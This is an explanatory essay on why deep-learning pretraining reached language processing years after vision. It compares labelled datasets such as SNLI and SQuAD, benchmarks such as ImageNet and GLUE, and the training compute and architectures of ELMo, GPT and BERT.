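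BERT's lead on GLUE looks only a little like AlexNet's contest win, because BERT's closest rival there, GPT, was also a pretrained Transformer, while AlexNet's closest rivals used hand-designed features.

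## Explanation: language had no labelled dataset that taught general skills

Vision's reusable networks learned from labelled photographs, while ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT learned from plain text. One explanation for the delay in language is that researchers had no labelled text that could do ImageNet's job. The argument goes like this:

1. To produce a reusable network, a dataset must contain millions of examples and represent the problems of its field. These are Ruder's two conditions.

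2. ImageNet met both, with over a million labelled photographs and features that proved useful in most visual tasks.

3. No labelled text dataset met both, so language had to wait for a method that did not need labels.

A labelled dataset probably doesn't need millions of examples to teach general skills, since Huh and colleagues got 78% of ImageNet's benefit for object detection using a quarter of its images. It is harder to judge whether a dataset represents a whole field.

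### The candidates

Ruder considered several labelled datasets, of which these three were the most prominent.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Text | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (2016) | 107,785 questions | Paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles | Mark the words that answer the question |
| SNLI (2015) | 570,152 sentence pairs | Photo captions, and sentences written in response | Decide whether the second sentence is true, possibly true or false, given the first |
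| English–French translation (2014) | About 40 million sentence pairs | Existing human translations | Write the sentence in the other language |

In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) named ImageNet as an example of how a large, realistic dataset can advance a field. They paid online workers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in it. One paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" A system has to connect "under" with "causes", so SQuAD can teach it to match different wordings of the same fact. But every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph, and about half are names, dates or other numbers. Only 14% of a sample of questions required combining several sentences. The task doesn't require a system to judge the tone of a review, for example.

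SQuAD was also about a twelfth the size of ImageNet's contest set, but cost was probably not the main obstacle to a larger dataset. Workers earned $9 an hour and had about four minutes for each of 23,215 paragraphs, so wages came to roughly $14,000. At that rate, a million questions would have cost about $130,000 in wages, not counting fees and checking. Researchers could plausibly have raised that sum if they had been confident that question answering was the right task.

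*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI. About 2,500 workers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote three new sentences for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". A network can learn from this that dogs are animals and that nobody runs and sits at the same time. It learns much less about arguments, opinions or events that unfold over several sentences, because captions mostly describe a single visible scene. MultiNLI, released in 2017, added 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing.

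Translation datasets were easily large enough. McCann and colleagues argued that translation suited transfer because a translator must reproduce a sentence without losing information. But a network can translate a sentence well without determining whether it is plausible or what it implies. Apart from the gain in question answering, their translation network improved on word vectors by only 0.2 to 2.7 points across six tests.

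### Shortcuts in the labels

Networks could also label many SNLI pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, called the hypothesis. That should not be enough to tell whether the hypothesis follows from the caption, called the premise. Yet the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, the classifier was right about 53% of the time.

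The classifier was picking up the workers' habits. To write a false sentence, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also signalled a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For a true sentence, workers replaced specific words such as "dog" with general ones such as "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since "animal" and "outdoors", which came from their example of a true sentence, became signs of one. For a possibly true sentence, workers often added a reason or purpose, which made it longer.

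Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. It had clearly learned something about how the two sentences relate, but the easy pairs inflated its overall score of 86.5%.

Asking any writer to produce a sentence for a given label seems to encourage shortcuts, even when the writer is not careless. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on sentences written by people and 88% on sentences written by GPT-4. Classifiers given only the hypothesis do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), but that dataset came later and has only about 163,000 training pairs.

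SNLI's shortcuts help explain why a network could do well on it without learning much that was useful elsewhere. They probably did not discourage many researchers from using SNLI before 2018, because Gururangan and colleagues did not publish their results until that year.

### Transfer from labelled text

The best test of the argument is whether training on one labelled text task helped with others. Mou, Meng and colleagues trained a network to separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews, using 550,000 examples, in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* (2016). Copying its layers raised accuracy on a smaller set of reviews from 75.1% to 81.4%. But it did not help with sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a number or a place. Accuracy on that task was 90.4% with the copied layers and 90.8% without.

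Similarly, training on SNLI added about six points on another entailment dataset but none on recognising paraphrases. In vision, by contrast, Yosinski and colleagues had found that layers trained on natural objects were still useful for man-made ones.

Mou and colleagues used small networks, which may have limited transfer. The training task probably mattered too, because ULMFiT later learned to predict words in Wikipedia and then nearly halved the error in classifying questions.

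Conneau and colleagues got better results from SNLI in 2017. They trained an LSTM on it, froze the weights and used the network to turn sentences into vectors for other tasks. The main rival was skip-thought, which learns from unlabelled text by predicting the sentences before and after a given one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Untrained LSTM | Skip-thought | SNLI | SNLI and MultiNLI | Best specialised system |
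|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 77.5 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Product reviews | 81.3 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Subjective or objective | 89.6 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 95.5 |
| Opinion phrases | 88.7 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Types of question | 85.8 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 92.4 |

A model trained on SNLI beat skip-thought on four of the five tasks. It trained in less than a day, while skip-thought had taken a month and learned from 64 million sentences. Conneau and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that inference data might do for language what ImageNet had done for vision.

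The untrained LSTM, which had random weights and used ordinary pretrained word vectors, came within 1.1 to 3.3 points of the one trained on SNLI. Most of the performance therefore came from the word vectors rather than from training on SNLI. Specialised systems were still ahead on most tasks, whereas frozen ImageNet networks had beaten specialised vision systems at several tasks by 2014.

### Language modelling against labelled tasks

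Ruder proposed language modelling instead. It teaches grammar and meaning without labels, and could serve many of the more than 4,500 languages that have over 1,000 speakers. He also tentatively suggested a theoretical reason why it might work. A network trained on ImageNet in effect learns 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, one for each category, and a language model learns one for each word in its vocabulary. A model trained on many tasks from a field is more likely to do well on a new task from that field. Ruder acknowledged that researchers still didn't understand well why either kind of pretraining worked, and that most common sense is hard to learn from text alone.

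In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared pretraining tasks using the same kind of text and similar LSTMs. They tested how well a small classifier could predict each word's part of speech and grammatical role from the frozen networks. Language models trained on one million sentences did better than translation networks trained on five million and skip-thought networks trained on 63 million. The test may have favoured language models slightly because, like the classifier, they make a prediction for every word.

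*Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (Wang, Hula et al., 2018) made a broader comparison of 19 pretraining tasks, testing the frozen networks on GLUE. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, leaves out CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Pretraining task | Training examples | GLUE average | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
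| Translation into German | 3.4 million | 68.1 | 74.6 |
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Language modelling | 30 million | 70.4 | 75.3 |

Language modelling had the highest average of any single task, but its lead came mostly from CoLA, where it scored 30.7 and MultiNLI scored 16.7. MultiNLI was slightly ahead on the other eight tasks, in small part because it was one of them. These differences are small, given that repeated runs with random weights varied by about 0.4 points. Every network in the study, even the untrained one, also used ELMo's pretrained layer for reading words, which probably narrowed the gaps.

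Pretraining on translation did no better than random weights, which is strong evidence against translation as language's equivalent of ImageNet. But language modelling beat labelled inference data only modestly in these small, frozen networks. The smaller version of BERT, with all its weights fine-tuned, averaged 78.8 on the same tasks, so the choice of pretraining task can explain only part of BERT's success.

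Labelled data were still useful after language modelling. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, gave pretrained models extra training on labelled tasks such as MultiNLI before fine-tuning them. BERT's GLUE score rose from 80.4 to 81.8. GPT's score rose from 56.0 to 69.1 on the small entailment dataset where it had fallen short of an earlier system. But an unsuitable extra task could lower scores. When Wang and colleagues used translation into German as the extra task, the smaller BERT's average fell from 78.8 to 73.9.

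### How much information the labels contain

The rough calculation that Krizhevsky and colleagues made for ImageNet's labels also works for text. With N possible answers for each label, a dataset's labels contain at most

number of labels × log₂ N

bits of information. For SNLI, this is 570,000 × log₂ 3, or about 0.9 million bits.

| Data | Answers to predict | Choices for each | Bits for each, at most | Total bits, at most |
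|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 570,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.9 million |
| ImageNet contest set | 1.28 million | 1,000 | 10 | 13 million |
| BERT's hidden words | 495 million | 30,000 | 14.9 | 7.4 billion |
| English–French translation | 800 million | 30,000 | 14.9 | 12 billion |

The figure for BERT covers one pass through the 3.3 billion words that Devlin and colleagues used, with 15% hidden. It counts each word as one token. The translation figure assumes 20 tokens per French sentence and a vocabulary as large as BERT's. ImageNet's labels could contain about 14 times as much information as SNLI's, and BERT's hidden words could contain over 500 times as much as ImageNet's labels.

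These totals are upper limits. Many hidden words are easy to guess from the words around them, so they contain far less than 14.9 bits. The totals also do not measure usefulness. If someone labelled each ImageNet photograph with a random number from 1 to 1,000, the labels would contain the full 10 bits each, but a network would learn nothing about objects from them.

The experiments support the same conclusion. Translation has the highest total in the table but transferred poorly. Zhang and Bowman also trained networks to reproduce their input sentence, which gives as many words to predict as language modelling on the same text. The networks learned to copy almost perfectly but did worse than language models on the grammatical tests and did not consistently improve with more data.

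### Unlabelled text was available years earlier

The main objection to this explanation is that the models of 2018 did not need labels, and the text they used was not new. Phang and colleagues trace ELMo's training sentences to a 2013 collection, and the books used for GPT and BERT to one from 2015. ULMFiT learned from 103 million words, about an eighth as many as Collobert and colleagues had used in 2011. Skip-thought learned from the same collection of books as GPT, three years earlier. A shortage of data alone therefore cannot explain the delay.

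Researchers may have lacked a clear idea of which task to train on. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (Min, Ross and colleagues, 2021) attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of choosing a self-supervised task. It puts more weight on the need for much larger models and collections of text, though ULMFiT's small training set is evidence against the need for much more text.

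The evidence in 2017 was conflicting. Conneau and colleagues wrote that language researchers had not yet found the best supervised task for capturing the meaning of a sentence. In the results they collected, vectors from a translation network scored 64.7% on film reviews, while simply combining word2vec vectors scored 77.7%. But McCann and colleagues cited work in which translation networks had beaten language models at judging how similar two sentences were.

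ImageNet's example may also have encouraged researchers to look for labels, since *A Survey on Contextual Embeddings* (2020) describes both groups' work as motivated by ImageNet.

Still, researchers had used language modelling for pretraining well before BERT. Min and colleagues trace the practice to 2008, and Dai and Le fine-tuned a whole language model in 2015. The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests one reason why nobody took the idea further sooner. With a small, frozen network, language modelling beat random weights by about two points, mostly because of one grammar task. A researcher who had seen that result in 2016 would have had little reason to expect BERT's success.

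## Explanation: vision had a clearer benchmark

Many researchers thought poorly of neural networks before 2012. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that attitudes began to shift only after deep learning did strikingly well on a benchmark that most researchers knew and understood. Wilson thinks the change might have come many years later without benchmarks like ImageNet. Language processing may therefore have changed later because it had no equally convincing benchmark.

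### What made the ImageNet contest convincing

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Language had such benchmarks well before 2018, so the explanation needs a stricter definition of "clearer."

Researchers should agree on the task and on one headline score, or the losers can dispute the result. Hidden test answers make it harder to tune a system to the test, and a yearly contest compares rivals under the same conditions. Existing methods must also leave enough error for a better one to win by a wide margin. Success should carry over to other tasks, or the people working on those tasks have little reason to switch.

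The table compares the ImageNet contest with three of the main language benchmarks before 2018. In parsing, a program works out the grammatical tree of a sentence. The usual test was a set of newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, whose trees people had checked by hand.

| | ImageNet contest | Penn Treebank parsing | Translation contests | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed task | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each pair of languages | Yes |
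| One headline score | Top-5 error | Share of correct phrases | BLEU, alongside human judgements | Overlap with the correct answer |
| Hidden test answers | Yes | No | Yes, until the contest closed | Yes |
| Yearly contest | Yes | No | Yes | No, a permanent leaderboard |
| Much error left | Yes, 25.8% in 2011 | Little, with scores above 90 out of 100 | Yes | Yes in 2016, much less by 2018 |
| Success carries over | Widely | Partly, as an input to other programs | Slightly | Little evidence of it |

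Among text tasks, translation had the benchmark most like the ImageNet contest, and it was also where deep learning first won decisively. This fits the explanation, but translation also had far more training data than most text tasks, so either the benchmark or the data could explain the win.

BLEU scores were harder to interpret than ImageNet scores. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) points out that a sentence has many good translations, so BLEU can compare a program's output with several human versions. Even so, a good translation can score badly if its wording is unusual. It is easy to understand what getting 16.4% of photographs wrong means, but a BLEU score of 34.8 means little without another system's score to compare it with.

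SQuAD is a better test of the explanation because it had nearly everything the vision benchmark had except a yearly contest. The first system that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for it in 2016 scored 51.0. By early 2018 the best single system scored 84.4, and most of that progress came from neural networks. Results on SQuAD showed that deep learning worked on one language task, but this success did not give researchers working on other tasks a network to reuse.

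The ImageNet contest's clearest advantage over all three was that success on it carried over to many other tasks. This was due at least as much to the photographs and labels as to how the organisers ran the contest, so the benchmark explanation partly depends on the one about labelled data.

### Errors in ImageNet's labels

The ImageNet contest's labels were less accurate than they looked. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from AI models, relabelled the contest's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers use to compare models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of photographs that show none of the 1,000 categories. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper is an American sidewinder.

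A third of the photographs had more than one valid label. A picture labelled "computer mouse", for example, also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. Earlier relabelling projects found between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to first asking annotators to label every visible object. The contest already allowed for photographs with several valid labels by accepting five guesses for each.

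An error rate of 12% is hard to reconcile with the 99.7% accuracy that an independent group found in a sample of the 2009 database. Stricter checking probably explains much of the difference, because the new annotators worked on groups of similar categories, studied each category before labelling it, and looked up animal species online.

Wrong labels make small differences between programs unreliable, but they can hardly reverse a large one. If n is the share of wrong labels, one program's measured lead over another is

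lead = (1 − n)·A + n·B

where A is its lead on the correctly labelled photographs and B is how much more often its guesses include the wrong label on the others. AlexNet's lead in 2012 was 9.8 percentage points. Suppose that 12% of the test labels were wrong and that AlexNet was really no better than the runner-up, so A is zero. B would then have to be 9.8 / 0.12, or about 82 points. In other words, AlexNet would have had to match the wrong labels 82 percentage points more often than its rival, which is not plausible. For a lead of one point, B would need to be only about 8.

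The new labels give a direct test of how well the old ones rank models. Volkov and colleagues measured ten recent models against both sets, leaving out photographs with no valid label. Only four of the 45 possible pairs of models changed order, and the models in each of those pairs had been at most 1.7 points apart on the old labels. For instance, EfficientNetV2 went from 1.25 points ahead of SigLIP 2 to 0.2 points behind.

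The corrections raised the scores of general-purpose models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 points. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, probably because they had learned some of the labels' mistakes. This makes comparisons between the two kinds of model less fair, but it was less of a concern in 2012, when every entrant had trained on ImageNet's labels.

Volkov and colleagues conclude that noisy benchmarks were defensible while models trailed humans by a wide margin. Studies cited in *Position* (2026) support their caution about close results. In those studies, the choice of test set often decided which model scored higher, and random variation between training runs could exceed the reported gains.

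### Language had shared benchmarks first

Speech and language researchers were using shared tests with withheld answers more than twenty years before the first ImageNet contest. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, traces the practice to a collapse in funding. In the 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, helped persuade American funders to stop paying for most research on machine translation and speech recognition. Pierce complained that a typical speech project was "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything definite from it.

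Jelinek's group at IBM answered this criticism by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data with an automatic score. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) describe how such a programme worked:

1. The organisers published a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it.

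2. The US standards institute, NIST, released software that computed the scores.

3. Participants received shared training data, while the organisers kept back other data for periodic public tests.

Participants also had to explain their methods to one another when they presented their results, according to *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018). Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel like they were back in kindergarten. But the tests gave DARPA evidence of steady progress, and the agency extended the method to translation, summarisation and other text tasks.

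The habit then spread through the field. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that people had once judged language systems by whether a demonstration amazed them. One recalled that after the release of the Penn Treebank in 1993 and the first results on it, "the climb started". Most dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Church and Hestness remember it as slightly earlier. They recall that evaluation sections were unusual in the early 1990s, but that most papers had one a decade later. They add that machine learning made the same change later than language processing did.

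A general lack of benchmarks therefore cannot explain why deep learning transformed language processing later than vision. Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed even thought that benchmarks had held neural networks back until 2011, because the emphasis on scores deprived ideas of funding if they did not do well immediately. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, report nearly the opposite view from colleagues, who said that researchers were slow to appreciate deep networks because they had no way of checking whether the idea was good. Both views could be right about different periods, because shared scores count against a method until it outperforms the alternatives, and then help it. In 2011, the networks that Collobert and colleagues built performed only about as well as engineered systems.

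Shared tests can also produce steady progress without a sudden change of method. Liberman wrote in 2010 that speech recognition and translation had become usable through very many small improvements, with no major breakthrough.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises an argument by the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) that benchmarks shaped which methods survived in machine learning. Several rival approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that measured little besides accuracy. Deep networks did well on such benchmarks because making the networks larger reliably improved their scores. Researchers who needed a record score to publish were also safest improving a method that already worked.

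Vision's clearer benchmark helps explain why its researchers abandoned hand-designed features so fast once AlexNet won. It does less to explain the delay in language processing, where researchers had been competing on benchmarks for longer. If anything, they should have been ready to switch just as fast once one method won across many tasks.

### A single score for general ability

Language processing lacked an accepted measure of how well one system did across many tasks. Church and Hestness compare the situation with the computer market of the late 1980s. Manufacturers published different speeds for different programs, so buyers could not easily tell which machine was best overall. In 1988 a group of engineers founded SPEC, a benchmark that ran each machine on a range of programs and combined the results into one number. Church and Hestness regard that number as a measure of "general-purposeness".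 They argue that general-purposeness is probably what people care about most in models like ELMo and BERT too, but that papers reported a separate column of results for each task.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, provided a comparable number for language in April 2018. They combined nine existing datasets, chosen because researchers already accepted them as interesting and difficult. A team can use any kind of model. It runs the model on the test sentences and uploads the answers to a website, which computes

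GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9

where each s is the score on one task. If a task has two measures, the website averages them first. For instance, BERT got 89.3 and 72.1 on the two measures for recognising duplicate questions, so its score for that task was 80.7.

Wang and colleagues deliberately included several tasks with little training data, expecting that researchers who trained a separate model from scratch for each task would eventually be unable to compete.

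Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people did. They gave paid workers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on each of up to 500 test examples. For tasks with two measures, the table shows their average. The best system in May 2019 was a version of BERT trained on several tasks at once.

| Task | Training examples | BERT | Best system, May 2019 | People |
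|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Is the film review favourable? | 67,000 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 364,000 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 393,000 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 |
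| Does the sentence answer the question? | 108,000 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 91.2 |
| Entailment (small dataset) | 2,500 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 93.6 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? | 634 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| **GLUE score** | | **80.5** | **83.9** | **87.1** |

People were still 3.2 points ahead overall, but their whole lead came from the pronoun task. It counts as much as any other, even though its test set has only 146 examples. No system had done better on it than one that always gave the most common answer. On the other eight tasks, people averaged 85.9 and the best system 86.2. (The system took a newer version of the question-answering test, on which BERT had scored 1.6 points higher, so the two were about level.)

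Nangia and Bowman reasonably call their human baseline conservative. The workers did badly at spotting duplicate questions, partly because the researchers could not work out simple instructions that matched the existing labels, whereas BERT could learn what the labels meant from 364,000 examples. On test examples where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5.

By early July 2019 a system called XLNet had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human baseline, less than fifteen months after the GLUE paper appeared. A successor, SuperGLUE, had already come out that May. It had eight tasks chosen to be harder for models and, like GLUE, averaged the task scores. People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE, about 20 points more than a system based on BERT. Models passed that baseline in January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3. The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. Li and Krishna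 write that it ended once the best models reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with about 95% for people.

### Whether GLUE caused the turn

GLUE cannot have prompted the first successes of pretraining, because ULMFiT and ELMo both came out before it. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested for the GLUE paper already used ELMo and scored 70.0.

GLUE probably made the advantage of pretraining easier to see. It gave GPT and BERT a common scale, and its small datasets favoured models that had already learned about language from other text. The best overall score rose by almost 14 points in just over a year, which was much easier to grasp than separate records on nine tasks. But BERT also set records on SWAG, which was not part of GLUE, and on SQuAD, which GLUE included only in a modified form, so researchers would surely have noticed it anyway.

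A score like GLUE's might have helped more if it had existed earlier. It was technically possible, since researchers had been sharing datasets for years and the score is only an average. Dai and Le tested their pretrained network only on classifying documents, and a standard set of varied tasks might have encouraged them to find out whether it could do more.

But the early results would probably not have persuaded many people, because in mid-2018 the best specialised systems still outperformed a standard network with ELMo. A general benchmark could have led researchers to put more effort into reusable models, but it could not have shown a large advantage for them until someone built one that performed much better.

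## Explanation: language needed more computing power and a parallel architecture

Nobody built a language model with a large lead across many tasks until 2018, possibly because training one was impractical before then. The two separate claims behind this explanation are that pretraining on text took more computation than the hardware of 2012 could provide, and that recurrent networks, the standard choice for text, could not make good use of the hardware that did exist.

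### How much computation each model took

Researchers measure the cost of training in FLOP, the total number of additions and multiplications. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate it. One is to count the operations the network needs for each example and multiply by the number of examples. The other starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

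OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies both methods to AlexNet. Training took about 5.5 days, or 475,000 seconds, on two graphics cards that could each do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI assumes that the cards averaged a third of that speed, which gives a total of about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Counting the operations in the network gives nearly the same answer.

The last column of the table shows how long each model's training would have taken on AlexNet's two cards at that speed, ignoring memory limits.

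| Model | Hardware | Training time | Total FLOP | Time on AlexNet's cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 GTX 580 graphics cards | 5–6 days | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5–6 days |
| Google's translation system, English to French (2016) | 96 K80 graphics cards | 9 days | 1.4–2.1 × 10²⁰ | 4–6 years |
| ELMo (2018) | 3 GTX 1080 graphics cards | 14 days | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5 weeks |
| GPT (2018) | 8 P6000 graphics cards | 25 days | 1.8–4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7–15 months |
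| BERT, larger version (2018) | 64 TPUs (Google's own chips) | 4 days | 1.9–2.8 × 10²⁰ | 6–9 years |

The ELMo figure, the higher GPT figure and the lower BERT figure come from *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The other GPT and BERT figures come from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Vaswani and colleagues give the lower figure for the translation system, and the higher one follows from OpenAI's hardware numbers.

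All of these figures are rough. Epoch AI considers its most reliable entries accurate to within a factor of three and its least reliable to within a factor of 30. Its entry for ELMo is a thousand times lower than Clark and colleagues' figure and is almost certainly a mistake, since the three graphics cards used to train ELMo could have done that many operations in minutes.

Epoch AI also lists a much higher figure for the translation system, 6.6 × 10²¹, which would be more than 20 times BERT's. This matches a calculation by OpenAI, which multiplied the figure in the table by about 32 because the version Google put into service trained on far more data. OpenAI guessed the multiplier by taking a midpoint between 10 and 100. Without the multiplier, the figure for a single translation network is about the same as BERT's. The group of networks that gave Google its best English–French score used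 1.1 × 10²¹, or four to six times as much as BERT.

At least one company therefore had enough computing power to train BERT two years before BERT appeared. It used that power for translation, training a separate network for each language pair in its experiments.

### What earlier hardware could have trained

A small university group could not have trained BERT or GPT in 2012, but it probably could have trained ELMo. The AlexNet entry with a 16.4% error rate averaged the predictions of five similar networks, and training them took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, three-quarters of ELMo's total.

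ULMFiT needed even less computing power. It trained in one day on one graphics card, according to Manning's *More on Contextual Word Representations and Pretraining*. If the card had the average peak speed that Epoch AI gives for cards used in 2018, and ran at 30% of that speed, training took about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, half as many as training a single AlexNet.

Much more computation was available by 2014. OpenAI estimates that the translation network built by Sutskever and colleagues that year took 7 to 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than twice as many as ELMo. Large projects from 2014 to 2016 used about 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, it estimates, a range that includes both GPT and BERT. A shortage of hardware could therefore have delayed BERT until about 2015 or 2016, but it can hardly explain why ELMo and ULMFiT did not appear until 2018.

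Later research suggests that hardware was even less of a limit. Clark and colleagues trained a small Transformer called ELECTRA to tell which words in a text are original and which have been replaced by a second network with plausible alternatives, such as "car" for "painting" in "the artist sold the painting". ELECTRA learns from every word in the text, whereas BERT learns only from the 15% chosen for prediction.

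After six hours of training on one graphics card, the small ELECTRA averaged 74.1 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 71.2 for ELMo. This training took 8.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, which AlexNet's cards could have done in about a day. After four days of training, the small ELECTRA scored 79.9, compared with 78.8 for GPT. AlexNet's cards would have needed about 16 days for the same computation.

Nobody could have built ELECTRA in 2012, because it depended on the Transformer and on lessons from BERT. Some of those lessons came from experiments that used a lot of computing power, so having more of it might have helped researchers discover methods that needed less sooner. But 2012 hardware would have been enough to pretrain a useful language model if researchers had known how.

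### Devlin's cost argument

Pretraining without labels was a familiar idea in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out of AlexNet to keep their experiments simple, but they expected it to help, especially if computing power grew faster than the supply of labelled data.

In lecture slides on BERT, Jacob Devlin says pretraining on whole sentences was not popular before ELMo because it took too much computing power for what it seemed to offer. Good results required a model 10 to 100 times bigger than in ordinary training on labelled data, trained for 100 to 1,000 times as many steps, so pretraining took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation.

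Devlin then imagines an experiment in 2013. A well-tuned LSTM trains for eight hours and classifies sentiment with 80% accuracy. Pretraining the same network as a language model takes a week and raises accuracy to 80.5%. Reviewers respond, "Who would do something so expensive for such a small gain?"

The argument is persuasive because researchers rarely start with a model that needs thousands of times more computing power. They try a smaller version first, and a disappointing result gives them little reason to continue. Something like this happened with ELMo's predecessor, which much the same team published in 2017. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, the team tested it only on tagging tasks, where it gained 1% or less. In Manning's figures, the score for recognising names rose from 90.87 to 91.93, using a language model trained on 800 million words. Making that language model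 much larger added only about 0.3 points.

But Devlin's example uses invented numbers, and some real results were much better. Dai and Le's pretraining cut the error on film reviews by at least a third in 2015, although word2vec vectors alone brought much of that gain. ULMFiT is even stronger evidence against the argument. By Epoch AI's averages, researchers' graphics cards in 2018 were about six times as fast as in 2013, so ULMFiT's one day of pretraining would have taken about six days in 2013. That is close to the week in Devlin's example, but the pretraining roughly halved the error on film reviews compared with starting from random weights.

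The gain from a week of computation thus depended on how well researchers knew how to use it. Devlin's argument applies better to BERT, whose results depended on a large model and a long training run.

### Parallel and sequential computation

The second claim is that language processing needed a network that could do more of its calculations in parallel. Graphics cards are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. A recurrent network cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, because it needs the memory from that word. Self-attention, the Transformer's use of attention within a single text, does not need the result from one word to start on the next.

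Vaswani and colleagues compare the two with formulas in which n is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the text and d is the length of each token's vector. The table applies these formulas to a text of 512 tokens with vectors of 1,024 numbers, the sizes used in the larger BERT. The last column shows how many steps information must take to get from one end of the text to the other. Shorter paths make it easier for a network to learn connections between distant words.

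| Layer | Main term | Operations | Steps that must happen in order | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | 537 million | 512 | about 512 |
| Self-attention | n² × d | 268 million | 1 | 1 |
| Convolutional, filters three tokens wide | 3 × n × d² | 1.6 billion | 1 | about 6, with spaced-out filters |

The table understates how much computation self-attention needs, because its main term covers only the comparison of words with one another. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) points out that the layer also has to compute the queries, keys and values, which adds a term proportional to n × d². A Transformer layer then passes each word through two more sets of weights.

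However, a full Transformer layer does about 60% more work than an LSTM layer of the same width, counting all the large multiplications. The LSTM layer has four sets of weights, each applied to both the current word and the previous memory, for a total of 8nd², or 4.3 billion multiplications. The Transformer layer needs 12nd² + 2n²d, or 7.0 billion. Its advantage is that it can process all 512 tokens at once.

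Recurrent networks can make up for some of this by processing many texts at once. BERT was trained on batches of 256 texts with 512 tokens each. On such a batch, an LSTM layer could process 256 tokens at a time, one from each text, while a Transformer layer could process all 131,072. Larger batches would use more of the hardware's capacity, but Vaswani and colleagues note that memory limits how many long texts fit in a batch.

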